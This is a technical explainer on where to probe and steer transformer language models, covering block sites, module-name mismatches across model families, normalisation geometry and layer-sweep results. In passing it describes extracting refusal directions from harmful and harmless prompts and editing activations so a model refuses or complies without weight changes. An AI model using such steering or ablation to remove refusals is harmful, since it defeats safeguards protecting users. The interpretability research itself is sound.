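# Choosing the layer and site for probing and steering transformer language models

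## Where a transformer can be read or changed

A transformer language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text by passing one vector per token through a stack of similar processing units, called blocks or layers. The vectors computed along the way are the model's activations. A simple classifier can often be used to detect from the activations whether a request is harmful, and altering them while the model runs can make it refuse or comply without changing its weights.

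Anyone who wants to probe or steer a transformer has to choose a layer and then a site, which is the exact tensor inside that layer to record or change. Papers tend to report the layer but not the site. Yet two sites in the same layer can hold quite different vectors, and code usually selects a site by module name, which can refer to different sites in different models.

### The block and its sites

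The standard design is the pre-norm block. Write h for the vector at one token position as it enters the block. The block then does two things:

h_mid = h + Attn(LN1(h))

h_next = h_mid + MLP(LN2(h_mid))

Attn is the attention sublayer, the only part of the block that moves information between token positions. Its input is the normalised vectors of this position and all earlier ones. MLP is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. LN1 and LN2 are normalisation steps, usually RMSNorm in recent models. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) writes RMSNorm as g ⊙ h / RMS(h), which divides the vector h by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain g.

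Each sublayer adds its output to the existing vector, so the vector that leaves a block is the original token embedding plus the outputs of every sublayer so far. This running sum is the residual stream. In a pre-norm model, the layer normalisations LN1 and LN2 act only on the copy that goes into each sublayer, and the stream stays unnormalised until a final normalisation after the last block.

The two equations create the following sites.

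| Site | Tensor | What takes it as input |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream before the block | h | LN1 and the first addition |
| LN1 output | LN1(h) | the attention sublayer only |
| Single attention head | one slice of the joined head outputs | the attention output projection |
| Attention output | Attn(LN1(h)) | the first addition |
| Residual stream between the sublayers | h_mid | LN2 and the second addition |
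| LN2 output | LN2(h_mid) | the MLP only |
| MLP inner activation | the vector between the MLP's linear maps | the MLP's last linear map |
| MLP output | MLP(LN2(h_mid)) | the second addition |
| Residual stream after the block | h_next | the next block |

*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou et al., 2026) tracks eight outputs per block: both normalisations, the attention output, both residual sums, and three points in the MLP. A model with 32 blocks therefore offers 256 candidates, not counting individual attention heads. The LN2 output turns out to be a good one to probe in language models. In this paper, "residual stream" means only h_next, the sum at the end of the block. Other authors also use it for h or h_mid, so the term alone does not identify the tensor.

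An attention sublayer runs several heads in parallel, each of which forms its own weighted average over earlier positions. The model code joins the head outputs into one vector and multiplies it by an output projection, `o_proj`. A researcher can isolate one head by extracting its coordinates from the input of `o_proj`. The default configuration in Hugging Face's *modular gemma2* (2024), the source file for Google's Gemma 2 in the Transformers library, has 8 heads of 256 coordinates each, so the fourth head occupies coordinates 768 to 1023, counting from 0.

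In the same configuration, sites differ in size. The residual stream has 2,304 coordinates, the joined heads 2,048 and the inner MLP activation 9,216. Using a direction from the inner MLP activation in the residual stream will therefore stop the program with an error. The other sites in the table (the three points on the residual stream, the two normalisation outputs and the two sublayer outputs) all have 2,304 coordinates, so a vector from any of them can be used at any other without an error, even if the result is meaningless.

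Each site also holds one vector per token, so a study must choose which tokens to use. Two studies that use the same layer and site can therefore still work with different vectors. Odonnat and colleagues average over all content tokens, excluding special tokens such as the end-of-text marker, while Vu and Nguyen use the final token of the input.

### Probes, mean differences and steering

Let x be the activation at the chosen site and position. A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on such activations while the model's own weights stay frozen. For a concept that is either present or absent, the usual form is logistic regression:

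p(concept present) = σ(w · x + b)

Here σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights w and the offset b. The probe's accuracy on held-out examples measures how well a linear rule can detect the concept at that site.

The mean difference needs no training. It is the average activation on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it:

d = mean(x | with) − mean(x | without)

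Vu and Nguyen compute candidate directions for refusal from 416 harmful instructions and 512 harmless ones. They record the output of both normalisation steps in every block, so a 32-block model would yield 64 candidate directions, one for each site in each layer.

Steering changes x during generation. The common additive form is

x′ = x + α · d̂

where d̂ is the direction scaled to length 1 and α sets the strength and sign. A related edit, directional ablation, subtracts from x its component along d̂, so that nothing of the direction remains at that site. The vector for steering need not come from a mean difference; a researcher can also use the probe's w. The two generally differ, because w is whatever separates the training examples best, and that depends on how the activations vary within each group as well as on where the two averages lie.

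Models have different numbers of blocks, so studies compare their layers by relative depth, a layer's position as a share of the total. Layer 14 of 32, counted from 0, has a relative depth of 14/32, or about 0.44. Odonnat and colleagues also count from 0 but divide by the index of the last layer, 31, so the first block is at 0%, the last is at 100%, and layer 14 is at 45%. This difference rarely matters. It is easier to be off by a whole block, because "layer 14" ordinarily means the 14th block but means the 15th in papers that count from 0. The library's indexing can add to the confusion. According to the documentation page Hugging Face's *OLMo2*, the list of `hidden_states` that a model returns starts with the embeddings, so entry 14 is the output of the 14th block, which is layer 13 when counting from 0.

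In the Gemma 2 code, the tensor named `last_hidden_state` is the output of the final normalisation, not the raw residual stream after the last block.

### One module name, several tensors

Researchers usually reach a site through a hook, a function that they attach to a named module in the model code. Each time the module runs, the framework passes its output to the hook, which can record or replace it. The tensor being studied therefore depends on which module the researcher names. The name `post_attention_layernorm` appears in the code of several model families, but the module does not have the same role in all of them.

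In Llama, Meta's model family, `post_attention_layernorm` is LN2. The evidence is indirect and comes from OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The Hugging Face file *modular olmo* builds OLMo's block on Llama's, swapping in OLMo's own normalisation and attention modules. Hugging Face's guide for contributors, *Add a model with modular transformers*, compares OLMo's forward pass line by line with that of its successor, OLMo 2. OLMo's code adds the attention output to the residual stream, applies `post_attention_layernorm` to the sum, and feeds the result to the MLP. The name describes the norm's position after attention. Microsoft's C# code for Mistral, *MistralDecoderLayer.cs*, has the same names in the same order. Qwen also belongs in this group, since Vu and Nguyen list Qwen 2.5 beside Llama 3 among the models with RMSNorm before each sublayer, and its Hugging Face code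 keeps Llama's module names.

Gemma 2 has four normalisation steps per block instead of two. Its `post_attention_layernorm` normalises only the attention sublayer's output, before it is added to the residual stream. A separate module, `pre_feedforward_layernorm`, serves as LN2, and a fourth normalises the MLP output before it is added to the stream. Gemma 3 uses the same arrangement.

In OLMo 2, a third case, the block keeps only the two normalisations applied to the sublayer outputs. The code removes `input_layernorm` (LN1), and attention and MLP both take the raw residual stream as input, though attention also applies RMSNorm to the queries and keys internally. The commit history on SemanticDiff includes a step that renames the two normalisation modules "to reflect their ops better". The new names describe OLMo 2 well, but Llama's code uses one of them for a different operation.

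| Model family | Attention half | MLP half | Input of `post_attention_layernorm` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Qwen 2.5, Mistral | h + Attn(N(h)) | h_mid + MLP(N(h_mid)) | h_mid |
| Gemma 2 and 3 | h + N(Attn(N(h))) | h_mid + N(MLP(N(h_mid))) | attention output |
| OLMo 2 | h + N(Attn(h)) | h_mid + N(MLP(h_mid)) | attention output |
| Original transformer (2017) | N(h + Attn(h)) | N(h_mid + MLP(h_mid)) | no fixed module name |

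Each N is a normalisation step with its own learned gain. The last row is post-norm in the original sense, where the normalisation acts on the sum and therefore on the residual stream itself. People sometimes call OLMo 2 post-norm as well, because its normalisations come after the sublayers, but its stream remains a plain running sum, as in Llama. The labels "pre-norm" and "post-norm" are therefore not specific enough to identify a site.

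### What a copied hook does

A script that probes the LN2 output of a Llama model also runs without error on Gemma 2, because the module exists there and its output has the width of the residual stream. But on Gemma 2 the script records the normalised contribution of one attention sublayer. That tensor lacks whatever earlier blocks wrote into the stream at the same position, except what the sublayer has just copied over. If a probe that works well on Llama is less accurate on Gemma 2, that is no evidence that Gemma 2 represents the concept less clearly at that depth.

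With steering the mismatch is worse. In Llama, a vector added to this module's output goes into the MLP and nowhere else:

h_next = h_mid + MLP(LN2(h_mid) + α · d̂)

In Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, the same line of code adds the vector to the normalised attention output, which is then added to the residual stream. The result is h_mid + α · d̂, which is ordinary residual-stream steering. The edit reaches this block's MLP and stays in the stream for every later block. Using the same code to compare the model families at equal α would therefore mix an edit to one MLP's input with an edit to everything downstream.

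Some mismatches are easy to notice. VaultGemma, another Google model, inherits Gemma 2's block, but its source file *modular vaultgemma* deletes `post_attention_layernorm`, so a hook on that name fails at once. A hook on `pre_feedforward_layernorm` fails the same way in Llama. OLMo 2 has no LN2 output under any name, so a researcher following an instruction to probe or steer "at LN2" has to pick another site and report the change.

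Module inputs and outputs also differ between libraries. In the Llama code of vLLM, a library for serving models quickly, `post_attention_layernorm` receives the attention output and the residual stream as separate tensors, adds them, and returns both the normalised vector and the new sum. A hook that expects a single tensor will break or edit the wrong one. Documentation is also unreliable. vLLM's reference page for OLMo 2 describes the layer as a "typical transformer block" with normalisation before attention and before the MLP, which is Llama's arrangement and contradicts Hugging Face's code. torchtune, a training library from PyTorch, uses a clearer name for the first normalisation, `sa_norm`, named after the self-attention it feeds.

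In any model, one forward pass can show what a normalisation module acts on, by recording the block's input h, the attention output, and the module's input. If the module's input equals h plus the attention output, the module normalises the residual stream, as in Llama. If it equals the attention output alone, the model is arranged like Gemma 2 or OLMo 2, and the MLP's input shows which. Readers don't need this check when a paper states its site as an expression, such as LN2(h_mid) at the 14th block.

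### What a choice of layer has to answer

After choosing a site, a researcher may want to know at which layers the concept is readable, at which layers changing it changes behaviour, and how much the change damages unrelated answers. A layer sweep of probes, which trains the same probe afresh at every layer, tests readability. Testing the effect on behaviour requires intervening at each layer and scoring the generated text. It also requires a control that adds random directions of equal size, since any large enough push will change the output somehow. A layer where steering works but unrelated answers become incoherent may be a worse choice than one with a weaker effect.

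Nothing in the block equations implies that the same layer will be best by all three criteria. The residual stream keeps what earlier sublayers added unless a later one cancels it, so a concept can remain readable many layers after the last computation that depended on it. A probe at such a layer would score well, but an edit there might not change the model's behaviour.

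## What the architecture implies for an edit at each site

Part of what an edit does follows from the block equations alone. They determine how much of the edit remains after the next normalisation and which sublayers receive it. They also explain why a steering coefficient that works well at one layer can do almost nothing at another, or ruin the output.

### What normalisation removes

For a vector h with n coordinates, RMSNorm computes

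N(h) = g ⊙ h / RMS(h), with RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + hₙ²) / n)

where g is the learned gain. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, point out that the root mean square scales with its input: RMS(c·h) = c·RMS(h) for any positive c. The factor c therefore cancels:

N(c·h) = g ⊙ c·h / (c·RMS(h)) = N(h)

Doubling the residual stream doesn't change the next sublayer's input. The same is true with LayerNorm, the older normalisation that also subtracts the mean of the coordinates.

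An edit to the residual stream can therefore reach the next sublayer only by turning h. For a small edit δ, the change in the sublayer's input is approximately

N(h + δ) − N(h) ≈ g ⊙ δ⊥ / RMS(h)

where δ⊥ is the part of δ perpendicular to h. The part along h drops out. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) also notes the factor of 1/RMS in this derivative, which means that a fixed edit counts for less when the stream is large.

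The length of the stream still matters further on, because each sublayer output turns a long vector less than a short one. Suppose a researcher multiplies the stream by β at some layer. Writing F for the next sublayer, the sum after it is

β·h + F(N(β·h)) = β·(h + F(N(h)) / β)

and the next normalisation removes the outer β. The same step repeats at every later sublayer. Multiplying the stream by β thus has exactly the same effect as leaving it alone and dividing every later sublayer output at that position by β. This holds for Llama and for Gemma 2. It fails for OLMo 2, where the sublayers take the raw stream as input.

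### The angle of an added vector

If the unit direction d̂ is perpendicular to h, then h and α·d̂ are the two short sides of a right triangle, and adding α·d̂ turns the stream by

angle = arctan(α / ‖h‖)

With α = 8, the edit turns h by about 22° when h has norm 20 and by about 2.3° when h has norm 200. These first estimates assume that the steering direction is perpendicular to h, which is usually close to true for unrelated directions in a space of several thousand dimensions.

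A concept direction may already have some alignment with h. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, derive the coefficient for that case. Let c be the cosine between h and d̂ before the edit and γ the cosine that the researcher wants afterwards:

α = ‖h‖ · (γ·√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

With c = 0 this reduces to the arctan formula. The bracketed terms depend only on angles, so the coefficient needed for a given change of angle is proportional to the norm. Raising the cosine from 0 to 0.5 requires α ≈ 12 at norm 20 and α ≈ 115 at norm 200.

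### Residual norms grow with depth

Residual stream norms differ enough between layers to matter. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (Heimersheim and Turner, 2023) reports that norms in the 48-layer GPT2-XL grow by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, which compounds to a factor of almost 5. A coefficient α that turns the stream by 22° at layer 5 would turn it by less than 5° at layer 41, and one tuned to give 22° at layer 41 would give about 63° at layer 5. A layer sweep at fixed α therefore changes the angle as well as the layer.

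Other measurements show the same trend at different rates. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B, over the range of layers it analyses in each. Vu and Nguyen found exponential growth in all six of their models, at rates that differed even within one family. But Heimersheim and Turner saw the norm fall over some of the layers in some models from the research group EleutherAI. The norm of a text's first token also follows a different curve from that of later tokens.

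A running sum should grow to some extent. If L layers each add an independent vector of length 1, the expected squared norm is L, so the norm is about √L. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) uses this to argue that a later layer must write a vector of similar size, about √L, to have any real influence on the sum. If every layer writes a fixed share of the current norm, the growth becomes exponential. Heimersheim and Turner suggest a related explanation, as a guess: because a sublayer receives only normalised input, it is hard for it to cancel an old feature precisely but easy to outweigh it by writing something larger. Consistent with this, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that the matrices that write into the stream grow in norm with depth, while those that take input from it stay about constant.

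Gemma 2 and 3 normalise each sublayer output before adding it to the stream, which is called Peri-LN. The length of each addition is then at most √n times the largest output gain. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the magnitude of the stream grows at most linearly with depth in Peri-LN models, but has no such bound in plain pre-norm models. *Peri-LN* (2025) also describes how pre-norm training can lead to exponential growth. The small factor for Gemma-2-2B is consistent with the theorem. The exponential curve that Vu and Nguyen report for a larger Gemma 2 model is also compatible with it, because output gains that rise with depth can produce such a curve below the bound.

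Norms also vary between tokens at the same layer. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found them tightly concentrated in seven models, but Aparin and Gaintseva's figures show that this depends on the model and on which tokens one pools. They measured the standard deviation of the norm as a percentage of its mean, at 75% depth. For the last prompt token, it was 6% to 9% in six Llama and Qwen models and 53% in Gemma-2-9B-it. Over all prompt tokens, it was about 100% or more in every model, because typical norms differ by position and the first token's norm can be disproportionately large. For generated tokens, it was 11% to 21% in six of the seven models. One coefficient per layer therefore gives fairly even angles during generation in most of these models, but very uneven ones across a prompt.

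For these reasons, some methods scale the added vector by the norm at the point of the edit:

h′ = h + a·‖h‖·d̂

An edit perpendicular to h now rotates it by arctan(a) at every layer and token, or about 22° for a = 0.4. Replacing ‖h‖ with the layer's average norm over some calibration prompts takes less computation, but corrects only for differences between layers, not between tokens.

Published coefficients are hard to compare unless each paper states the length of its vector. A raw mean difference tends to be longer at layers where the activations are longer, so adding it with a coefficient of 1 at every layer already corrects for part of the growth in activation length. Scaling the vector to length 1 first removes that correction.

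### How far an edit reaches

When a researcher adds δ to the residual stream, the skip connections carry it to every later block. The final stream is the original stream, plus δ, plus any changes δ causes in the later sublayers' outputs. Those changes may reinforce or oppose δ. Even if they do neither, δ becomes a smaller share of the stream as the stream grows, which is one reason to expect a single-layer edit to fade with depth.

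An edit to the LN2 output goes no further than the MLP of the same block. Writing u for LN2(h_mid), the stream receives only the difference

MLP(u + δ) − MLP(u)

The resulting change in the MLP's output can point in a very different direction from δ, and it is close to zero if the MLP barely responds to δ. A later probe for δ may therefore find nothing even though the edit worked.

An edit to the LN1 output reaches only that block's attention sublayer. The edited vector supplies the query at its own position and the keys and values that later positions use, so within one block, an LN1 edit at a single token can change the attention output at every later token, whereas an LN2 edit changes only its own position.

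The vector at these two sites enters the sublayer's linear maps without further normalisation, so its length after an edit directly affects their output. Its scale is more predictable, though. With 2,304 coordinates and all gains equal to 1, the normalised vector has length 48 at any depth, and adding a perpendicular vector of length 8 turns it by 9.5°. Real gains are not all 1 and differ between layers, so a researcher should still measure the length.

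Adding δ to a sublayer's output is the same as adding it to the residual stream just after that sublayer, but directional ablation has different effects at the two sites. Removing a direction from the attention output deletes only what that sublayer wrote along it, while removing it from h_mid also deletes what earlier blocks wrote.

### Moving a direction through the gain

The learned gain stretches some coordinates and shrinks others, so the same concept has different directions on the two sides of a normalisation. Let d be the mean difference at h_mid. If norms are similar across examples, the mean difference at the LN2 output is close to

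g ⊙ d / RMS(h_mid)

A mean difference from the stream therefore needs to be multiplied by g, coordinate by coordinate, before it is used at the LN2 output, and one from the LN2 output needs to be divided by g before it is used in the stream. For example, with gains of 2 and 0.5, the stream direction (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5) at the LN2 output. A researcher who copies (1, 1) across unchanged steers 31° away from the correct direction.

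Probe weights and mean differences transform in opposite ways between the LN2 output and the residual stream. Leaving out the division by RMS, a probe at the LN2 output computes w · (g ⊙ h) = (g ⊙ w) · h, so the equivalent probe on the residual stream is g ⊙ w. A mean difference d would instead become d / g. Anyone reusing a published vector at another site therefore needs to know whether it is a set of probe weights or a mean difference.

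No single correction works for the whole model. *LayerRoPE* (2026) examines 16 language models and reports that the gains in front of the MLP generally grow and rotate with depth.

The LN2 gain can't add information for a linear probe. As long as no gain is zero, any linear rule on the LN2 output is equivalent to some linear rule on h_mid / RMS(h_mid). If a probe does better at LN2 than on h_mid, the advantage must come from removing the length of h_mid or from how rescaling the coordinates affects training and regularisation.

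### Rotating after each normalisation

Vu and Nguyen use this geometry to argue for extracting directions from the output of each normalisation and steering by rotating that output, which keeps its length. Activation norms grow with depth, so additive coefficients need tuning layer by layer. RMSNorm puts every activation on a sphere and then stretches the sphere by fixed gains, which suggests to them that concepts are encoded in an activation's direction rather than its length. They also cite von Rütte and colleagues' earlier finding that probes are more accurate on normalised activations.

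Vu and Nguyen's derivation splits h into a part along d̂ and a part perpendicular to it. Addition changes the first part, and directional ablation sets it to zero. Once normalisation fixes the length, both edits are rotations in the plane that contains h and d̂. Addition can turn h by any angle below 180°, while ablation always leaves it at 90° to d̂. Vu and Nguyen add that real normalisation layers only stabilise the norm, so the equivalence is approximate in practice. This is because every normalised vector has length √n before the gain is applied, but afterwards its length depends on its direction.

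They do not rotate in the plane of h and d̂, however, because it changes with every token and may contain other features. They use one fixed plane for the whole model. Its first axis b₁ is the candidate direction with the highest average cosine similarity to the candidates from all other sites. The second axis b₂ comes from the first principal component of the candidates, the line along which they vary most, after removal of its overlap with b₁. With P(x) for the projection of the activation x onto the plane, steering to the angle θ gives

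x′ = x − P(x) + ‖P(x)‖ · (cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

The part of x outside the plane stays as it was, and the part inside keeps its length.

The argument for controlling the angle is sound, but the choice of site needs more support. Norm-relative addition on the residual stream gives the same control over the angle without moving to a normalised site. Also, θ measures rotation within the plane, and the whole activation can turn by less. If the projection onto the plane is 30% as long as x, a 180° rotation within the plane turns x by only 35°, so the same θ can turn activations by different amounts at different tokens and layers.

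The gain also places normalised activations on an ellipsoid. A rotation preserves their length but generally moves them off the ellipsoid, so the sublayer may still receive inputs unlike those from training. Using a single plane also assumes that the concept keeps roughly the same direction after gains that differ between layers. In support of this assumption, Vu and Nguyen report that the candidate directions have high cosine similarity across some layers and drift smoothly within the plane.

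### Angle and norm measured separately

Aparin and Gaintseva tested the premise that activations encode concepts in their direction, and found that it held for sentiment, toxicity and truthfulness in the residual stream at 75% depth. They used seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets, two on sentiment and one on each of the other concepts. For every model and dataset, they trained three linear probes: on the raw activation, on the activation scaled to length 1, and on the norm alone. Scaling to length 1 never changed accuracy by more than 0.9 percentage points. The probes on the norm alone were 45% to 58% accurate, which is close to chance.

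Steering gave a less simple result. In one experiment, each activation was rotated until its cosine with the concept direction was γ, and its length was then multiplied by β. The experiment measured the change on the task, such as the share of positive continuations, and the perplexity on unrelated Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and is given here as a multiple of the unsteered model's value.

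| Target cosine γ | Perplexity ratio, original norm | Perplexity ratio, norm × 1.2 | Task change, original norm | Task change, norm × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.59 points | +0.84 points |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.03 points | +6.02 points |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.72 points | +7.33 points |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.45 points | +4.83 points |

At γ = 0.7, lengthening the vector by a fifth almost halves the perplexity ratio and changes the task score by less than 1.5 points. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that angle controls the semantic effect and norm controls stability. But the model is still badly damaged, with perplexity 83.5 times the normal value, and the task gain is smaller than at γ = 0.3 or 0.5. Most of the achievable gain is already present at γ = 0.3, where the norm makes almost no difference, so reducing the angle is a better remedy than increasing the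 norm.

They suggest that a strongly steered vector of fixed length has too little capacity left for other information. The scaling identity derived above suggests another explanation. Multiplying the stream by 1.2 is the same as dividing every later sublayer output by 1.2, so a longer vector weakens any response the last quarter of the network makes to an unusual input. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

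Aparin and Gaintseva's results count against strict norm preservation as a general rule. Plain addition turns the vector and also lengthens it, by about 40% when the cosine goes from 0 to 0.7. When they chose the coefficient separately for each token, so that addition and rotation reached the same angle, addition did much less damage at high γ. But with one coefficient for all tokens, restoring the original norm afterwards made little difference, so the benefit of extra length depends on the rest of the method. They edited only the residual stream, so their results do not show what length does at the normalised outputs that Vu and Nguyen rotate.

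### Early and late edits

After the final normalisation, the model multiplies the stream by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) writes this as

scores = W · N(embedding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs)

A vector added to the stream after the last block becomes one more term in this sum. The final gain rescales it, and the result raises the scores of tokens whose rows in W align with it. No later sublayer processes it. An early edit has the same direct term, but every later attention and MLP sublayer also receives it and may change its output as a result. The effect of an early edit can therefore be richer, but it is harder to predict from the vector alone.

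Depth also limits how an edit spreads between tokens. After the last attention sublayer, an edit at one position can affect later text only by changing the next token the model outputs.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured where this change from indirect to direct influence happens. They skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B on ten school-level maths problems and recorded how much the later layers' contributions changed. These contributions changed strongly when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model. Skipping a layer in the second half had a weak effect on later layers and almost none on later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top, but it changed the current token's prediction just as much. When they applied the final normalisation and output matrix to intermediate layers, the predictions also began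 to approach the final ones about halfway through the model.

In a related test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, Csordás and colleagues replaced the stream at one token with an uninformative average. On an arithmetic problem, this changed the answer's probabilities only when done before about the middle of the network. An edit made only to the prompt would probably have to come before that point, but one repeated at every generated token could still work in later layers because it acts directly on each prediction. The midpoint is a rough guide at best, since the evidence comes from a few maths prompts and removing a layer's output is not the same as adding a concept vector.

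### What the equations leave open

The equations give the angle of an edit, but its effect depends on the trained weights. Aparin and Gaintseva kept the norm and the concept cosine fixed and turned the rest of the activation by 0.2 radians, about 11°. In a small number of runs, perplexity rose by 15% to 21% when they turned it towards random directions, and by 32% to 43% when they turned it towards the directions in which activations vary most. Edits at two layers can also have different effects even when the norms and angles are equal, because the later sublayers may respond strongly to one direction and hardly at all to another.

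Researchers also cannot tell from the algebra at which layer a model first computes a concept, or which side of a normalisation is better for steering. They can test the second question by training a vector on each side of the same input normalisation.

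## What probes find at different depths

Probing layer by layer shows fairly well at which depths a linear rule can detect a concept, but the single best layer is often less certain than it looks.

### How a sweep works

To compare layers, a researcher runs each labelled text through the model once and saves one activation per layer, always from the same site and token position. The researcher then trains a logistic regression probe at each layer on some of the examples and tests it on the rest. A common score is AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. It is 0.5 at chance and 1 for perfect separation. Most of these sweeps use the residual stream, and probes at other sites in the same block can give different curves of score against layer.

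Each layer's score comes from a separately trained probe, so equal scores at two layers don't mean that the concept has the same direction at both.

Probe accuracy can rise with depth because blocks rearrange information about the text. They don't add any, since the text already determines every activation. A block can turn a property that depends on several words together into one that a linear rule can detect, and its attention sublayer can copy information to the token that the probe uses.

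In the early layers, a probe's accuracy on the last token partly reflects when attention copies information there. The model may have computed the concept some layers before that, at the words that express it. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy on pairs of sentences with matching structure. On the last token in Llama-3-8B, accuracy was close to 50% at the embedding layer and well above 50% at every later layer. The vector at the embedding layer represents only the last token, which carries almost no information about ambition.

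### From image classifiers to language models

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They probed image classifiers and found that the classes became easier to separate with every layer. This makes sense because the last layer of such a network is itself a linear classifier for the same classes. A language model learns to predict the next token, so there is no similar reason for a concept such as truth to be clearest in the last layer.

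Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, probed BERT, an early transformer that processes text in both directions. They measured how much each additional layer improved the score and how much weight a probe with access to all layers gave to each. Parts of speech became detectable in lower layers, followed by sentence structure, and then by relations of meaning such as which phrases refer to the same person.

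The logit lens is a probe that needs no training. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020) proposed it in *interpreting GPT*. It applies the model's own final normalisation N and output matrix W to the stream h_l after layer l:

scores at layer l = W · N(h_l)

The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, as if the model had stopped at layer l. Csordás and colleagues used this method on Llama 3.1 70B. An unintelligible result at an early layer is weak evidence that the layer lacks the information, because W fits the directions used at the end of the network, and earlier layers may use different ones.

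*Layer by Layer* (Skean et al., 2025) compared layers on 32 tasks that use a model's activations as general-purpose text features. Intermediate layers often outperformed the last layer.

### The best layer for truth in seven model sizes

The most systematic recent sweep is in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026). Wu and Wei trained a probe at every layer of all seven Qwen2.5 base models, using 100,000 labelled statements. They generated these short factual statements in pairs that differ only in the answer, such as whether a man served in the United States Army or the Marine Corps. The statements cover 37 relations, such as birthplace or political party, and no relation occurs in both the training and the test data. Each probe used the last token of the prompt, which is the same for every statement because it belongs to the chat template. Probe error here is 1 − AUROC.

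| Qwen2.5 size | Best layer | Relative depth | Layers after it | Error saved against the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 16 of 24 | 67% | 8 | 0.084 |
| 1.5B | 18 of 28 | 64% | 10 | 0.085 |
| 3B | 27 of 36 | 75% | 9 | 0.056 |
| 7B | 19 of 28 | 68% | 9 | 0.049 |
| 14B | 31 of 48 | 65% | 17 | 0.022 |
| 32B | 45 of 64 | 70% | 19 | 0.025 |
| 72B | 64 of 80 | 80% | 16 | 0.018 |

The best layer was always between 64% and 80% of depth. At the first layer, the error was close to chance, at 0.40 to 0.48. In every model, the error rose again after the best layer.

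Probing the best layer instead of the last reduces error by 0.084 in the smallest model and 0.018 in the largest, though the reduction doesn't shrink with every increase in model size. Larger models also have less error to remove, so the smaller reduction doesn't mean that the choice of layer hardly matters in them. In Wu and Wei's main experiment, which used a million labels, the single-layer probe's error was about 0.26 for the 0.5B model and 0.06 for the 72B model. Judging by those figures, the best layer removes roughly a quarter of the last layer's error at both sizes. The estimate is rough because the two experiments used different numbers of labels.

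The choice of tokens can matter as much as the choice of layer. In the 32B model, Wu and Wei replaced the last token with a learned weighted average over the last 64 positions. With 10,000 labels this lowered the error by 0.025, the same amount as moving from the last layer to the best one. With only 100 labels, the last token alone was better.

A probe can also take all layers as input. Wu and Wei tested a probe that joins the outputs of every layer, after dividing each by its root mean square so that the larger activations of later layers don't dominate. It needed about 10,000 to 30,000 labels to outperform the single-layer probe at classifying truth, and with 32 labels its AUROC was up to 0.28 lower. It also scores every token, so its advantage with many labels may not come only from the extra layers.

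### Other models and datasets

Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, ran sweeps on three chat models with weights compressed to 4 bits. The four datasets had 400 items each, and each item paired a prompt with a true or false answer from the dataset. The probe used the last token of the answer. The table gives the best block for a linear probe, with its AUROC in brackets.

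| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B (32 blocks) | Mistral-7B (32 blocks) | Qwen2.5-7B (28 blocks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 13 (0.914) | 16 (0.904) | 19 (0.915) |
| HaluEval-QA, answers with a source text | 15 (0.998) | 18 (0.998) | 19 (0.997) |
| FEVER, claims checked on Wikipedia | 17 (0.955) | 14 (0.960) | 20 (0.921) |
| Synthetic facts | 32 (1.000) | 18 (0.998) | 17 (1.000) |

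On the first three datasets, the best block in Qwen2.5-7B is the 19th or 20th. Wu and Wei also found that the 19th block was best in the base version of that model, using different statements and a different token. But in Llama and Mistral, the best blocks for these datasets lie between 41% and 56% of depth, so the band of 64% to 80% seems to hold for Qwen2.5 but not for language models in general.

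The best layer can also depend on which token position is probed. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) probed three sizes of Qwen3 on trivia, school maths and medical exam questions to predict whether the model's answer was wrong. They probed either before the model began to answer or at the second-to-last token after it had answered. In the 32B model, the median best layer across the three datasets was 53 of 64 before the answer and 57 after it. In the two smaller models, the median was the same at both positions. The dataset made a larger difference, with the best layer's median relative depth ranging from 0.58 for trivia before the answer to 0.89 for medical questions after it.

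Mrykhin and Malykh suggest counting layers from the end of the network, because the median best layer was 7 to 11 layers before the last one in all three sizes of Qwen3. In Qwen2.5, however, the best layer was 8 to 10 layers from the end in models up to 7B but 16 to 19 in the larger ones, so relative depth was the steadier measure. The Qwen3 medians also rest on only three datasets per model. On medical questions, the linear probe for the 0.6B model had an AUROC of 0.514 after the answer, so its best layer there is probably noise.

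### Five targets in one model

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, kept the model, questions and token fixed and changed only what the probe had to predict. The model was Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 blocks, and the probe used the last prompt token of each of 784 factual questions.

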